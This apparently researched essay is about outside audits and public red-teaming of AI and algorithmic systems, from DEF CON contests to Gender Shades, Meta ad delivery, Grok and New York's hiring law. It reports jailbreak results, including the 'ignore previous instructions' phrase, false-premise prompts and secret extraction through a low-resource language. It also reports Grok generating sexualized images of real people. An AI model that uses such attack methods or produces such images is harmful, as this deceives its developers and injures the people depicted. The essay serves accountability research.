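Some well-known tricks worked poorly, and telling a chatbot to ignore its previous instructions failed in all 580 attempts. Including a false claim in the question worked better. One participant asked how Qatar being the biggest producer of iron had affected the world economy, and the chatbot described the country's "large reserves of high-quality iron ore", although Qatar is not a significant producer. This fault matters even if nobody is attacking the chatbot, because a user who believed the claim could have asked the same question.

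### What the DEF CON figures mean

The judges accepted 42% of submissions (the slides give 45.39%, which does not match the counts in the same slides). Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) reported a success rate of 15.5%, which is lower because it divides the same 2,702 successes by all conversations, including those that participants chose not to submit.

The success rates for individual tasks partly measure how well participants could predict the judges' decisions. Participants could check a sum before submitting it, but whether an answer excuses forced labour is a matter of opinion. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* reports that the judges disagreed over whether a chatbot that rated doctors above other professions had called certain people more valuable or had only described the value of their work. The 76% success rate for mathematics therefore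 doesn't show that chatbots were nearly four times as likely to get a sum wrong as to excuse human rights violations.

Participants also chose their own tasks, so a task may have drawn few conversations only because it looked difficult or dull. They held 2,350 conversations about the credit card number but only 414 about whether a chatbot behaved worse in languages other than English. Andreas Haupt, a doctoral student who finished in the top ten, found that the chatbots were more likely to state falsehoods confidently in German, but few others tried to find such differences.

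The results also do not describe any particular product, so a buyer could not use them to choose a chatbot. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others added extra layers of protection. The published data did not link answers to the companies whose models produced them, as the organizers acknowledged in their report, summarized in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024).

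With better records, an organizer can correct for some of the differences between volunteers and ordinary users. Suppose 80% of the volunteers speak English and get bad answers 5% of the time, while 20% speak Spanish and get them 20% of the time. The overall rate is 8%. If the product's users are split evenly between the two languages, weighting the groups equally gives a better estimate, 12.5%. But weighting cannot correct for differences the organizer has not recorded. People who volunteer because a chatbot has already given them bad answers may ask about the subjects on which it does worst. Giving every volunteer a random selection of real users' questions would reduce this problem, but it would lose the unexpected findings that come from letting people explore.

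### Later contests and community evaluations

AI Village's *Generative Red Team 3* states that the 2023 contest uncovered no unknown flaws and no insights into improving the models. The contest's results were also hard for companies to use at scale.

The group responded with the stricter 2024 contest, which required statistical evidence of each flaw. Nearly 500 people tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that a panel including OLMo's own safety staff awarded cash for flaws and decided what to change in the model's documentation. This is clearer evidence than anything from 2023 that a developer acted on public findings, although documentation is easier to correct than a model's behaviour.

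AI Village says that participants in 2024 found new failures. They also found that some of the tests behind the model's description were faulty, so AI Village planned a third event with prize money for finding mistakes in the tests. But stricter rules also limit what people can submit. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a winner's account of the 2024 event, explains that entries had to be in English because the judges could not grade other languages.

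Singapore focused its contests mainly on language. In November 2024, its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) invited experts from nine Asian countries to test four models for harmful stereotypes. They helped write the list of biases that mattered in their own countries, which IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* sets out. More than 300 people then joined an online round.

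Campaign Asia's *Nearly 70% of bias incidents in AI LLMs occur in regional languages* reports that 86.1% of the biased answers took a single prompt, which suggests that ordinary users could get them with little effort. The 70% in the headline is harder to interpret because it depends on what share of the attempts were in regional languages. If 70% were, the models did no worse in those languages than in English.

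A second Singapore contest, in 2026, tested whether apps built on AI models would reveal secret information. The results were simple to check because a participant either obtained the secret or didn't. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a participant who needed 58 techniques and more than an hour to extract a secret in English. The same app revealed it immediately in reply to a simple question in Khmer, Cambodia's main language. This is one person's experience with one app, but it gives the developer a specific fault to investigate. The contest's 80 or so participants were experts in fields such as cybersecurity and linguistics, so the results are weaker evidence of what ordinary users can find.

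The largest contests also attract specialists. In 2025 the security company Gray Swan and Britain's AI Security Institute invited the public to attack AI agents, which can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000 (roughly 3%) succeeded, and every model failed many times. Gray Swan described the leading contestants as some of the best in the world at this work. Their skill is useful for finding security flaws but makes them a poor sample of the public.

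Some researchers are helping communities write their own evaluations. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) describes auditing tools that its researchers designed with educators in Hawai'i. It warns that companies may not get the best results from the crowdworking websites where they usually recruit user auditors. Workers on these sites may not resemble a product's users and may know nothing about Hawaiian classrooms.

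*MonitrLLM* (2026) presents a system that collects a community's everyday conversations with AI models, along with what each person was trying to do and whether they thought it had worked. Members can look for patterns in the failures that matter to them. This captures problems that no contest organizer would think to set as a task, but it relies on people recognizing a bad answer. A parent who doesn't realize that a chatbot gave the wrong medicine dose may record the conversation as a success.

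The industry practitioners interviewed for *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) had trouble recruiting suitable users and turning their reports into product changes.

### Are public contests just publicity?

Companies can gain a good deal from a public contest even if they fix nothing, because they look open to criticism and get a lot of cheap or free labour. Kucenko and colleagues cite the scholar Lopez, who argued that the bias bounty let Twitter claim transparency without giving meaningful access to the software's inner workings. Tech Policy Press' *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI Safety* made a related complaint about OpenAI's 2025 contest, which offered $500,000 in prizes. OpenAI had said that each new issue could become a reusable test, but the article called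 for more openness about how the company acted on such findings.

The DEF CON event was open to the same suspicion. Employees of Google and Cohere, which had both supplied models, helped write the report, and the companies saw it before publication. Sven Cattell, AI Village's founder, told CyberScoop that the agreements with the companies were "more constraining than I'd like".

The organizers replied that the alternative was private testing, with developers designing and judging their own tests. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence argued that public events bring in a wider range of views than professional red teams do. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic agreed that a company cannot test on this scale by itself and needs people from different backgrounds. Contests can also teach the public how AI fails, which *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) treats as a worthwhile goal in itself.

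These are good reasons to hold public contests, but they don't address the complaint that companies can ignore the results. The 2023 event drew a large crowd with varied backgrounds, but by AI Village's own account it found nothing new. The 2024 event had fewer than a quarter as many participants, but its organizers asked for evidence a developer could use, and the developer's staff were there to respond. Organizers could also require a company to agree beforehand to publish its response to each accepted finding by a fixed date, which would give companies that want only publicity little reason to sign up.

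## How outside findings change a technology

When outsiders report a fault in a company's product, the company can fix it, dispute the evidence or do nothing. Its choice depends largely on who else cares about the fault and what power they have over the company.

Sociologists studied this kind of influence long before chatbots. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argued in 1984 that engineers alone do not decide what a technology becomes. They called people who see a product the same way a "relevant social group", and argued that a design stabilises only when the important groups no longer see it as a problem. Their main example was the bicycle. In the 1870s the usual model had a huge front wheel with the rider on top. Athletic young men enjoyed the speed and danger, but many women and older men thought the machine unsafe, and makers tried a long series of lower designs to win them over. The air-filled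 tyre helped settle the design. Its makers sold it as a cure for vibration, which racing cyclists did not consider a problem, and people laughed at it until riders using it began to win races.

The political theorist Langdon Winner objected in 1993 that this method follows only the groups that make themselves heard. It leaves out groups too weak to influence the design, even those the technology affects most. His objection applies to AI because people often don't know that an AI system was used to evaluate them.

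### AIDS activists and drug trials

In *Impure Science* (1996), the sociologist Steven Epstein describes a well-documented case of outsiders changing how medical experts work. In the 1980s, Americans with AIDS who wanted an experimental drug usually had to join a clinical trial. Some trials gave half the participants a placebo, many turned away people who took other medicines, and some judged a drug by counting how many participants died.

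Trial participants broke the rules to stay alive. Some took their capsules to chemists to find out whether they contained the drug, and others pooled their pills so that everyone got at least a partial dose. This damaged the trials, because some people in the placebo group were secretly taking the drug.

Activists used the cheating to make a scientific argument. They said that a trial gives unreliable results if desperate people will break its rules, and that doctors learn little about their real patients from a trial that excludes anyone on other medicines. Some biostatisticians already believed the second point, so the activists were joining one side of an existing dispute. The protest group ACT UP demonstrated outside the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1988, and some of its members studied virology and statistics until researchers took them seriously. By the early 1990s, activists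 sat on committees of the government's AIDS trial network. More trials accepted people who took other medicines. The FDA also began to approve drugs based on early signs, such as counts of immune cells, before anyone knew whether patients lived longer.

Faster approval might have come without the activists, since drug companies and the Reagan administration wanted it too. The activists probably had more influence on who could join a trial, because neither the companies nor the administration had much reason to care about that.

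They also had bargaining power that most AI assessors lack. Researchers could not run a trial without patients' cooperation, whereas a chatbot's developer needs nothing from the academic who tests it.

The activists were sometimes wrong, and they sometimes disagreed. In 1993 Concorde, a large Anglo-French trial, found that giving the drug AZT early raised cell counts but did not prolong lives. The next year one activist group asked the FDA to hold back a new drug until a much bigger trial had tested it, and other activists fought the request. Most of the influential activists were white, educated men, although the epidemic was spreading among people who were not white and had less education.

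### From a finding to a change

Outside findings usually change a technology fastest when they embarrass the company that makes it, because the company can fix its own product without waiting for anyone else. But the company also gets to decide what counts as a fix.

Outside findings can lead customers to cancel their contracts. Flock Safety's cameras read number plates in more than 6,000 American communities. Journalists found that local police had searched the records on behalf of federal immigration authorities, and that some officers had used them to track former partners. At least 53 cities have cancelled their contracts, according to ICAAD, a human rights group. That is a real loss for Flock, but 53 cities are less than 1% of the communities it serves.

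Courts and regulators can force an unwilling company to change. A lawsuit needs a plaintiff who knows about the harm and can show that it breaks the law. A regulator can often start an inquiry without a plaintiff, but may take years to finish it.

A finding lasts longest when it becomes part of a standard test, because the test then applies to products built after someone first noticed the fault.

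The owner can also withdraw a product or a training dataset. In December 2023 Stanford researchers reported that LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to captioned images, included links to over a thousand confirmed or suspected images of child sexual abuse. The German non-profit that published the list took it offline at once and released a cleaned version the following August. Developers had already trained image generators on the original list, and withdrawing it did not change those models.

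### Gender Shades and the companies it named

For *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++. Because darker-skinned people made up as little as 5% of some existing test collections, the researchers built their own from photographs of members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They sent the companies their results in December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018.

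For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named.

| Company | Named in *Gender Shades*? | Error, all faces, 2017 | Error, all faces, 2018 | Error, darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error, darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
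| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4% |

The named companies did much better in 2018 than the unnamed ones, Amazon and Kairos. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too, from a worse starting point. Image recognition was advancing quickly at the time, and some of the progress would surely have come anyway.

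Other evidence makes it likely that the study sped up the companies' updates. All three companies it named released new versions within 190 days of receiving the results, and IBM and Microsoft mentioned the study when they announced theirs. Raji and Buolamwini think naming several competitors at once also helped, because each had reason to fear looking worse than the others.

IBM itself reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the rate in the re-audit, because it counted only the cases in which its software was at least 99% confident. Without the second outside test, people might have accepted IBM's figure as the final measure of how well it had fixed the software.

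The more lasting effect was on government testing. In December 2019 NIST reported demographic differences for 189 face recognition algorithms. Raji and colleagues credit *Gender Shades* with the change, though Raji co-wrote the re-audit and so is not a neutral judge. Other people were also applying pressure. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's software, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Jonathon Phillips of NIST and his colleagues had already shown in 2011 that algorithms from East Asia and from Western countries each did relatively better on local faces, but that finding went eight years without becoming part of the routine test, which suggests that publicity made the difference.

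In June 2020 IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to American police until a federal law governed the technology. The immediate cause was the protests after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. More than two years of evidence about error rates had not persuaded the companies to stop selling, but it had given critics of police face recognition a specific case to make.

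### Discriminatory advertising on Facebook

In October 2016 ProPublica bought a housing advert on Facebook that excluded people with an "affinity" for African American, Asian American or Hispanic culture. Facebook approved it within fifteen minutes. The company promised to fix the problem, but a year later ProPublica bought dozens of rental adverts that excluded Black people, Jewish people and other groups. Civil rights organizations sued. In a 2019 settlement, Facebook agreed to stop advertisers of housing, jobs and credit from choosing their audience by age, gender or postcode.

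This addressed the advertisers' choices but not Facebook's. An advertiser chooses who may see an advert, and Facebook's algorithm then selects which of those people see it. For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), researchers bought adverts with the same targeting and varied only the content. Adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, while adverts for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female.

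*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) tested whether differences in qualifications could explain why Facebook's algorithm showed job adverts to different proportions of men and women. It used pairs of jobs that need the same qualifications, such as delivery driving for Domino's, where most drivers are men, and for Instacart, where more are women. Facebook still showed the adverts to different proportions of men and women. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn, which suggests that a large advertising platform can avoid it.

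Facebook replaced one of its targeting tools with a version called Special Ad Audience, which was not supposed to use demographic data. Outside researchers found that the new tool's audiences were still biased.

The Justice Department sued in June 2022, after an investigation by the Department of Housing and Urban Development, and settled within days with the company, by then called Meta. Meta agreed to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing and to build a system to even out who saw housing adverts. It also paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act, according to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*. The order to change the algorithm mattered far more than the fine, which equalled about half a minute of Meta's revenue that year.

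The new Variance Reduction System compares two audiences, counting impressions, or times an advert appears on someone's screen. One is the eligible audience, meaning everyone the advertiser was willing to reach. The other is the audience that actually saw the advert. For each group g,

variance = ½ × Σ |g's share of the eligible audience − g's share of the actual audience|

If the eligible audience is half women and half men but women get 60% of the impressions, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. When the variance is too high, the system changes Meta's automatic bids to show the advert more often to the group that has seen it too little, or less often to the other. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* set targets of 10% variance or less for 91.7% of larger housing adverts by sex and for 81% by estimated race.

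Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, found three gaps in these terms:

- **Impressions are not people.** If an advert appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the two sexes have equal shares and the variance is zero.
- **A few adverts reach most of the audience.** The target for race lets 19% of adverts exceed the limit. In a sample of political adverts, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. There is no evidence that Meta exempts its largest housing adverts, but the terms would allow it.
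- **Meta can equalize by taking away.** Showing an advert to fewer people in the favoured group reduces the variance without helping anyone else.

They also tested the system from outside, with no help from Meta. They ran the same advert twice, once labelled as housing, which switches the system on, and once without the label. They did this 36 times, spending $20 on each advert. In all 18 tests that measured variance by race, it was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. Part of that result comes from their method, because the researchers could not see Meta's targets and estimated them from the average audience of the adverts that had gone through the system. But the audiences clearly did change. The audience for one hair product advert went from 60–65% Black to 43–44% Black.

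The system also reduced adverts' reach by about 10% on average and raised the cost of reaching each thousand people by 12%. In four of six tests of the hair advert, both groups being compared saw less of it. Imana and colleagues got better results by simply splitting the budget between groups, so the extra cost came from Meta's design rather than from fairness itself.

Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts. When the researchers labelled the hair advert as a job or credit advert, its audience was still 55–60% Black, little different from its audience without the system. The test used only one advert shown to three audiences, but it gives reason to doubt that a voluntary promise had the same effect as a court order.

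The official reviewer could not have discovered most of this. Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse for the role and paid it, with the Justice Department's consent. The department had announced that Guidehouse would "investigate and verify" compliance, but according to Imana and colleagues, the firm recalculated the variance from summary data that Meta supplied, ran no test adverts and received no information about costs.

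Any advertiser could see the option to exclude ethnic groups, so somebody would probably have exposed it before long even without outside scrutiny. Skewed delivery was much harder to notice. ProPublica found that even some advertisers were surprised that they could not reach a diverse audience when they tried, and researchers had to buy adverts to measure the skew. The housing department accused Facebook of biased delivery a few days before the 2019 study came out, so the study's publication did not start the government's case, but it gave the public evidence that the accusation was plausible.

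Court oversight of Meta ran until 27 June 2026. Unless it was extended, the settlement no longer stops Meta from weakening the system or switching it off. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by the reviewer and nothing about the final eighteen months. Outsiders can still check the system by repeating the paired test, which needs only an ordinary advertising account. Upturn's *Minimum Standards and an Evaluation of Meta’s Variance Reduction System* (2025) explains the test's lessons for lawyers and enforcement agencies that want to bring similar cases.

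### Sexualized images made with Grok

Grok is the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. Around the end of 2025, users found that it would alter photos of real people on request, and many used it to undress women. The victims included celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*.

Because Grok posted its pictures publicly in reply to users, outsiders could count them. AI Forensics, a European research group, examined about 20,000 images from the last week of December and found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing. The New York Times estimated that Grok posted 4.4 million images in nine days and that at least 41% were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 of about 4.6 million images and estimated that Grok had produced 3 million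 sexualized images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

The last figure, 23,000, is extrapolated from only about 100 images in the sample, each standing for 230 in the total. Because of sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more uncertainty. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, gives the figure as "at least 23,000", but it is a central estimate, not a minimum. The campaign group also saw the images without the requests behind them, so it could not tell how many started from a photograph of a real person. Even the lowest plausible figure would mean more than a thousand such images a day.

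X first warned users that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, as quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The company then limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of X's worldwide revenue. In mid-January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

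All of this happened before the two largest counts appeared on 22 January. The victims, other users and reporters had already raised the alarm, and X would almost certainly have restricted Grok without any estimate of the total. The counts mattered more to the debate over what should happen next, because they made it hard to dismiss the images as the work of a few people. The European Commission opened its own investigation four days later.

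The new limits only partly fixed the problem. When Reuters journalists later asked Grok to alter photographs of themselves and their colleagues, it produced sexualized images in 45 of 55 attempts in the first round. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that found explicit AI-generated images still on the platform.

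Regulators have moved more slowly than X did. The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December 2026, and Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation in October. Vergnolle points out that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed under the Digital Services Act assessed Grok. One report called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

A European ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the same week as Vergnolle's article. The Grok affair probably helped the ban pass, but she doubts that Europe needs new rules more than it needs to enforce the old ones. She has a point about X, which already had a duty that nobody enforced in time. But the ban covers companies that are not large platforms and so never had that duty.

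### Repairs that miss the larger problem

A company under pressure tends to fix only what the assessor measured. After *Gender Shades*, software got better at guessing gender, but police use face recognition to match a suspect's photograph to a name. NIST's 2019 tests showed that large racial gaps remained in matching. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family because software had wrongly matched him to a picture of a shoplifter.

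Fixing a flaw can also harm other people. IBM responded to the criticism by assembling a more diverse collection of faces from photographs on Flickr, without asking the people in them. Some critics never wanted the software to be more accurate. They thought an accurate system could be worse, because it could let the police identify everyone at a protest.

### Audit-washing

Audit-washing means using a weak or narrow audit to appear accountable. The audit may be competent, but the company misleads people by claiming it proved things the auditor did not examine.

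HireVue, which sells software for assessing job interviews, publicized a favourable audit in January 2021. The consultancy ORCAA had examined only one use of the product, ready-made assessments for early-career candidates, but HireVue's announcement could easily give the impression that its algorithms in general were free of bias. Raji and colleagues cite this as an example of how a company that controls publication can distort a hired consultant's work.

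Critics have faulted HireVue, Twitter and Facebook for promoting work on fairness while drawing attention away from harder problems, such as whether a product works at all. A hiring program that chose applicants by tossing a coin would treat men and women equally and would normally pass the four-fifths rule, so an employer who saw only the fairness audit might buy it without knowing that it didn't work.

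Pinch and Bijker had similarly observed in the bicycle trade that a dispute about a design can end because people come to believe the problem is solved, whether or not it is. Their example was an advertisement that promised "almost absolute safety".

An honest audit of one feature is better than none, provided the company publishes it and states its limits. To spot audit-washing, a buyer can ask which version and use of the product the auditor tested, and whether the auditor was free to publish a bad result. If the company will not answer, the audit deserves little weight. Laws that require an audit without specifying its scope make audit-washing worse, because they create demand for the cheapest audits.

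### Findings that nobody acted on

The famous cases make outside assessment look more effective than it is, because people remember the findings that led to changes. Most auditors in the 2022 survey had seen system owners ignore their recommendations.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long a correct finding can go without effect. The scheme used ordinary arithmetic, not machine learning, to look for people who had been overpaid welfare. The government assumed that people earned their annual income evenly across the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, and would receive a demand for money they did not owe.

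Government lawyers had advised in November 2014 that this did not comply with the law, but the scheme started in July 2015. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, so his rulings applied only to those cases, and it kept sending demands to other people. Lawyers reached the same conclusion in 2018, but the scheme continued.

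The scheme ended in November 2019, after Victoria Legal Aid took the government to court and its own solicitor-general confirmed that the scheme was unlawful. By then it had raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against some 433,000 people. ICAAD, which raises money for such work, concludes from this and similar cases that civil society "was the accountability system". That slightly overstates the case, since the outsiders succeeded only by getting a court involved. But the people inside the government who knew that the scheme was illegal had failed to stop it for five years.

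## The place of outsiders in laws, standards and codes

Robodebt's critics had to go to court because nothing in the scheme gave them a role. Lawmakers can create such a role in advance, for example by making companies hire an outside auditor or by inviting campaign groups to help draft the rules. Several governments have tried this with AI, and the results have depended heavily on details such as who decides whether a rule applies.

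### New York City's hiring-tool law

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the world's first law requiring companies to commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers private employers and city agencies that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people. An employer must get an independent audit every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days in advance (Langley, *NYC Local Law 144*, 2026). Fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500.

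The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group of applicants:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

Suppose a tool screens 600 applicants.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
| White women | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 30 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 18 | 18% | 0.60 |

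The ratio is 0.87 for all women compared with all men, and 0.80 for all Black applicants compared with all white applicants. Both satisfy the four-fifths rule, although Black women do much worse than everyone else. The city's rules therefore require ratios for combinations of sex and race as well as each separately. If a tool scores people instead of accepting or rejecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

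The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool, though the figure might help a rejected applicant sue under ordinary discrimination law. The audit also doesn't cover age, disability or whether the tool picks good employees.

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law by not posting an audit. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that their tool is exempt. The city's rules cover a tool only if it replaces human judgement or largely outweighs it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell these cases apart from a violation, a situation the researchers named "null compliance".

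Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. This might mean that the tools treat people fairly, but employers with bad results also had a reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them. If 100 employers commissioned audits and the 20 with low ratios kept theirs private, the public would see only the 80 good results.

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, did little to find the missing audits. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's work in December 2025 and called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the department checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at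 least 17 possible violations. It also reports that the department had received only two complaints in two years. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, operators directed only three correctly.

Two complaints from a city of more than eight million people are very weak evidence that employers were obeying the law. Applicants seldom know that software rejected them, and some of those who tried to complain probably never reached the right office.

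Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Better inspections should catch employers who ignore the law, but they will do less about employers who interpret it in their own favour unless the city also reduces those employers' discretion.

### Drafting the European code of practice

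New York's lawmakers decided what the auditors would measure, whereas the European Union invited outsiders to help write the detailed rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The EU's AI Act states the duties of these models' developers in broad terms, and a code of practice describes how to fulfil them. The code is voluntary, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that the European Commission approved it and plans to focus enforcement on whether signatories follow it.

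The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people took part. Four working groups covered transparency and copyright, risk identification, technical safeguards, and company governance.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | Opening meeting |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft, with two weeks for comments |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft, with comments due in mid-January |
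| 11 March 2025 | Third draft, with comments due by the end of the month |
| 2 May 2025 | Legal deadline, which the drafters missed |
| 10 July 2025 | Final code |
| 2 August 2025 | Developers' legal duties begin |

With so many participants, an open meeting gives each of them very little influence. If 1,000 people split evenly into four groups and each group met for two hours, each person would have about 29 seconds to speak. Written comments avoid this limit but take time to read. If 400 participants each sent five pages, the experts would have 2,000 pages to read and only a few weeks to produce the next draft. A campaign group with one employee working on AI also had just two to four weeks, the longest period including Christmas, to read and respond to each draft.

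Under these conditions, a small meeting with the drafters is far more useful than a place in the large one. The Commission held separate workshops for the developers of general-purpose models. This had some legal basis, because the AI Act lets the Commission invite developers to take part in drawing up a code, whereas campaign groups and academics "may support the process". It also made practical sense, since developers know which tests they can run and can refuse to sign the code.

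Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave large technology companies privileged access. Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the process in March 2025. Meta also objected, calling the draft requirements unworkable, and refused to sign the final code. A senior Google executive called an early draft a step in the wrong direction, though Google eventually signed.

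Campaigners objected most to the removal of large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that developers had to assess. The first draft included it, but by the third draft it had moved to a list of risks that developers could choose to consider. Only four kinds of risk were then compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI.

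The change suited developers who wanted fewer duties, but that doesn't prove they caused it. The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. Much simpler software can also cause discrimination, so the drafters could reasonably have thought that this risk fitted the definition poorly. The final code kept the four compulsory risks but also required developers to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. Campaigners therefore recovered part of what they had lost, though the developer decides which additional risks are serious enough to assess.

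External assessors gained more from the code than the dispute suggests. Signatories promise to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models before release, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. After release, they promise to give some independent evaluators free access and not to retaliate against them for testing a model or publishing findings, provided the evaluators follow certain rules. This is close to the safe harbour researchers had asked AI companies for. But each company sets the criteria for choosing who gets this access. It sends its full safety reports to the Commission and has to publish summaries only where they are necessary for dealing with a systemic risk.

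### Who writes technical standards

Technical standards supply much of the detail in the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software. Two European standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards in a joint committee. Once the Commission has accepted a standard, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the legal requirements the standard covers.

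The committee can therefore settle questions that the legislators left open. The Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy. A standard could let a company report one average, or it could require a figure for each group of users. The study of chatbots and abortion law showed that this choice matters a lot.

National standards bodies hold the votes in CEN and CENELEC. Some consumer groups and trade unions have a right to attend and comment but not to vote. In early 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory found that 55% of the AI committee's members worked for companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. A company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for years, which few charities can afford.

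Bogiatzis-Gibbons, in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, argues that adding a few campaigners would not be enough, because standards bodies, data scientists and professional campaign groups all settle disagreements by expert methods and so leave out people without the right qualifications. They also tend to discuss how to build a system properly rather than whether anyone should use AI for a purpose such as child protection. He proposes giving such decisions to citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public hear evidence and deliberate.

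He accepts that these assemblies are expensive and that the experts who advise them could capture them. An assembly would also be a poor way to decide how many test cases an accuracy measurement needs. It seems better suited to deciding first where AI is acceptable, a question that a standards committee has no particular authority to answer.

### The Illinois, New York and California laws

Three American states have passed closely related laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Most of the duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The laws concern "catastrophic risk", defined as the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as expert help with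 a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two laws have the same requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports. A developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk. When it releases a model, it must summarize its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

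Neither law requires developers to use an outside evaluator. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the current text of the RAISE Act, a developer that wrote "no third party was involved" would seem to meet the disclosure requirement. The original New York bill required yearly outside audits, but lawmakers removed that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law firm Akerman concludes that neither state has a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks.

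Illinois restored the audit. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives an overview). From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets these conditions:

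- The auditor must have experience of working with experts in frontier AI safety.
- Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.
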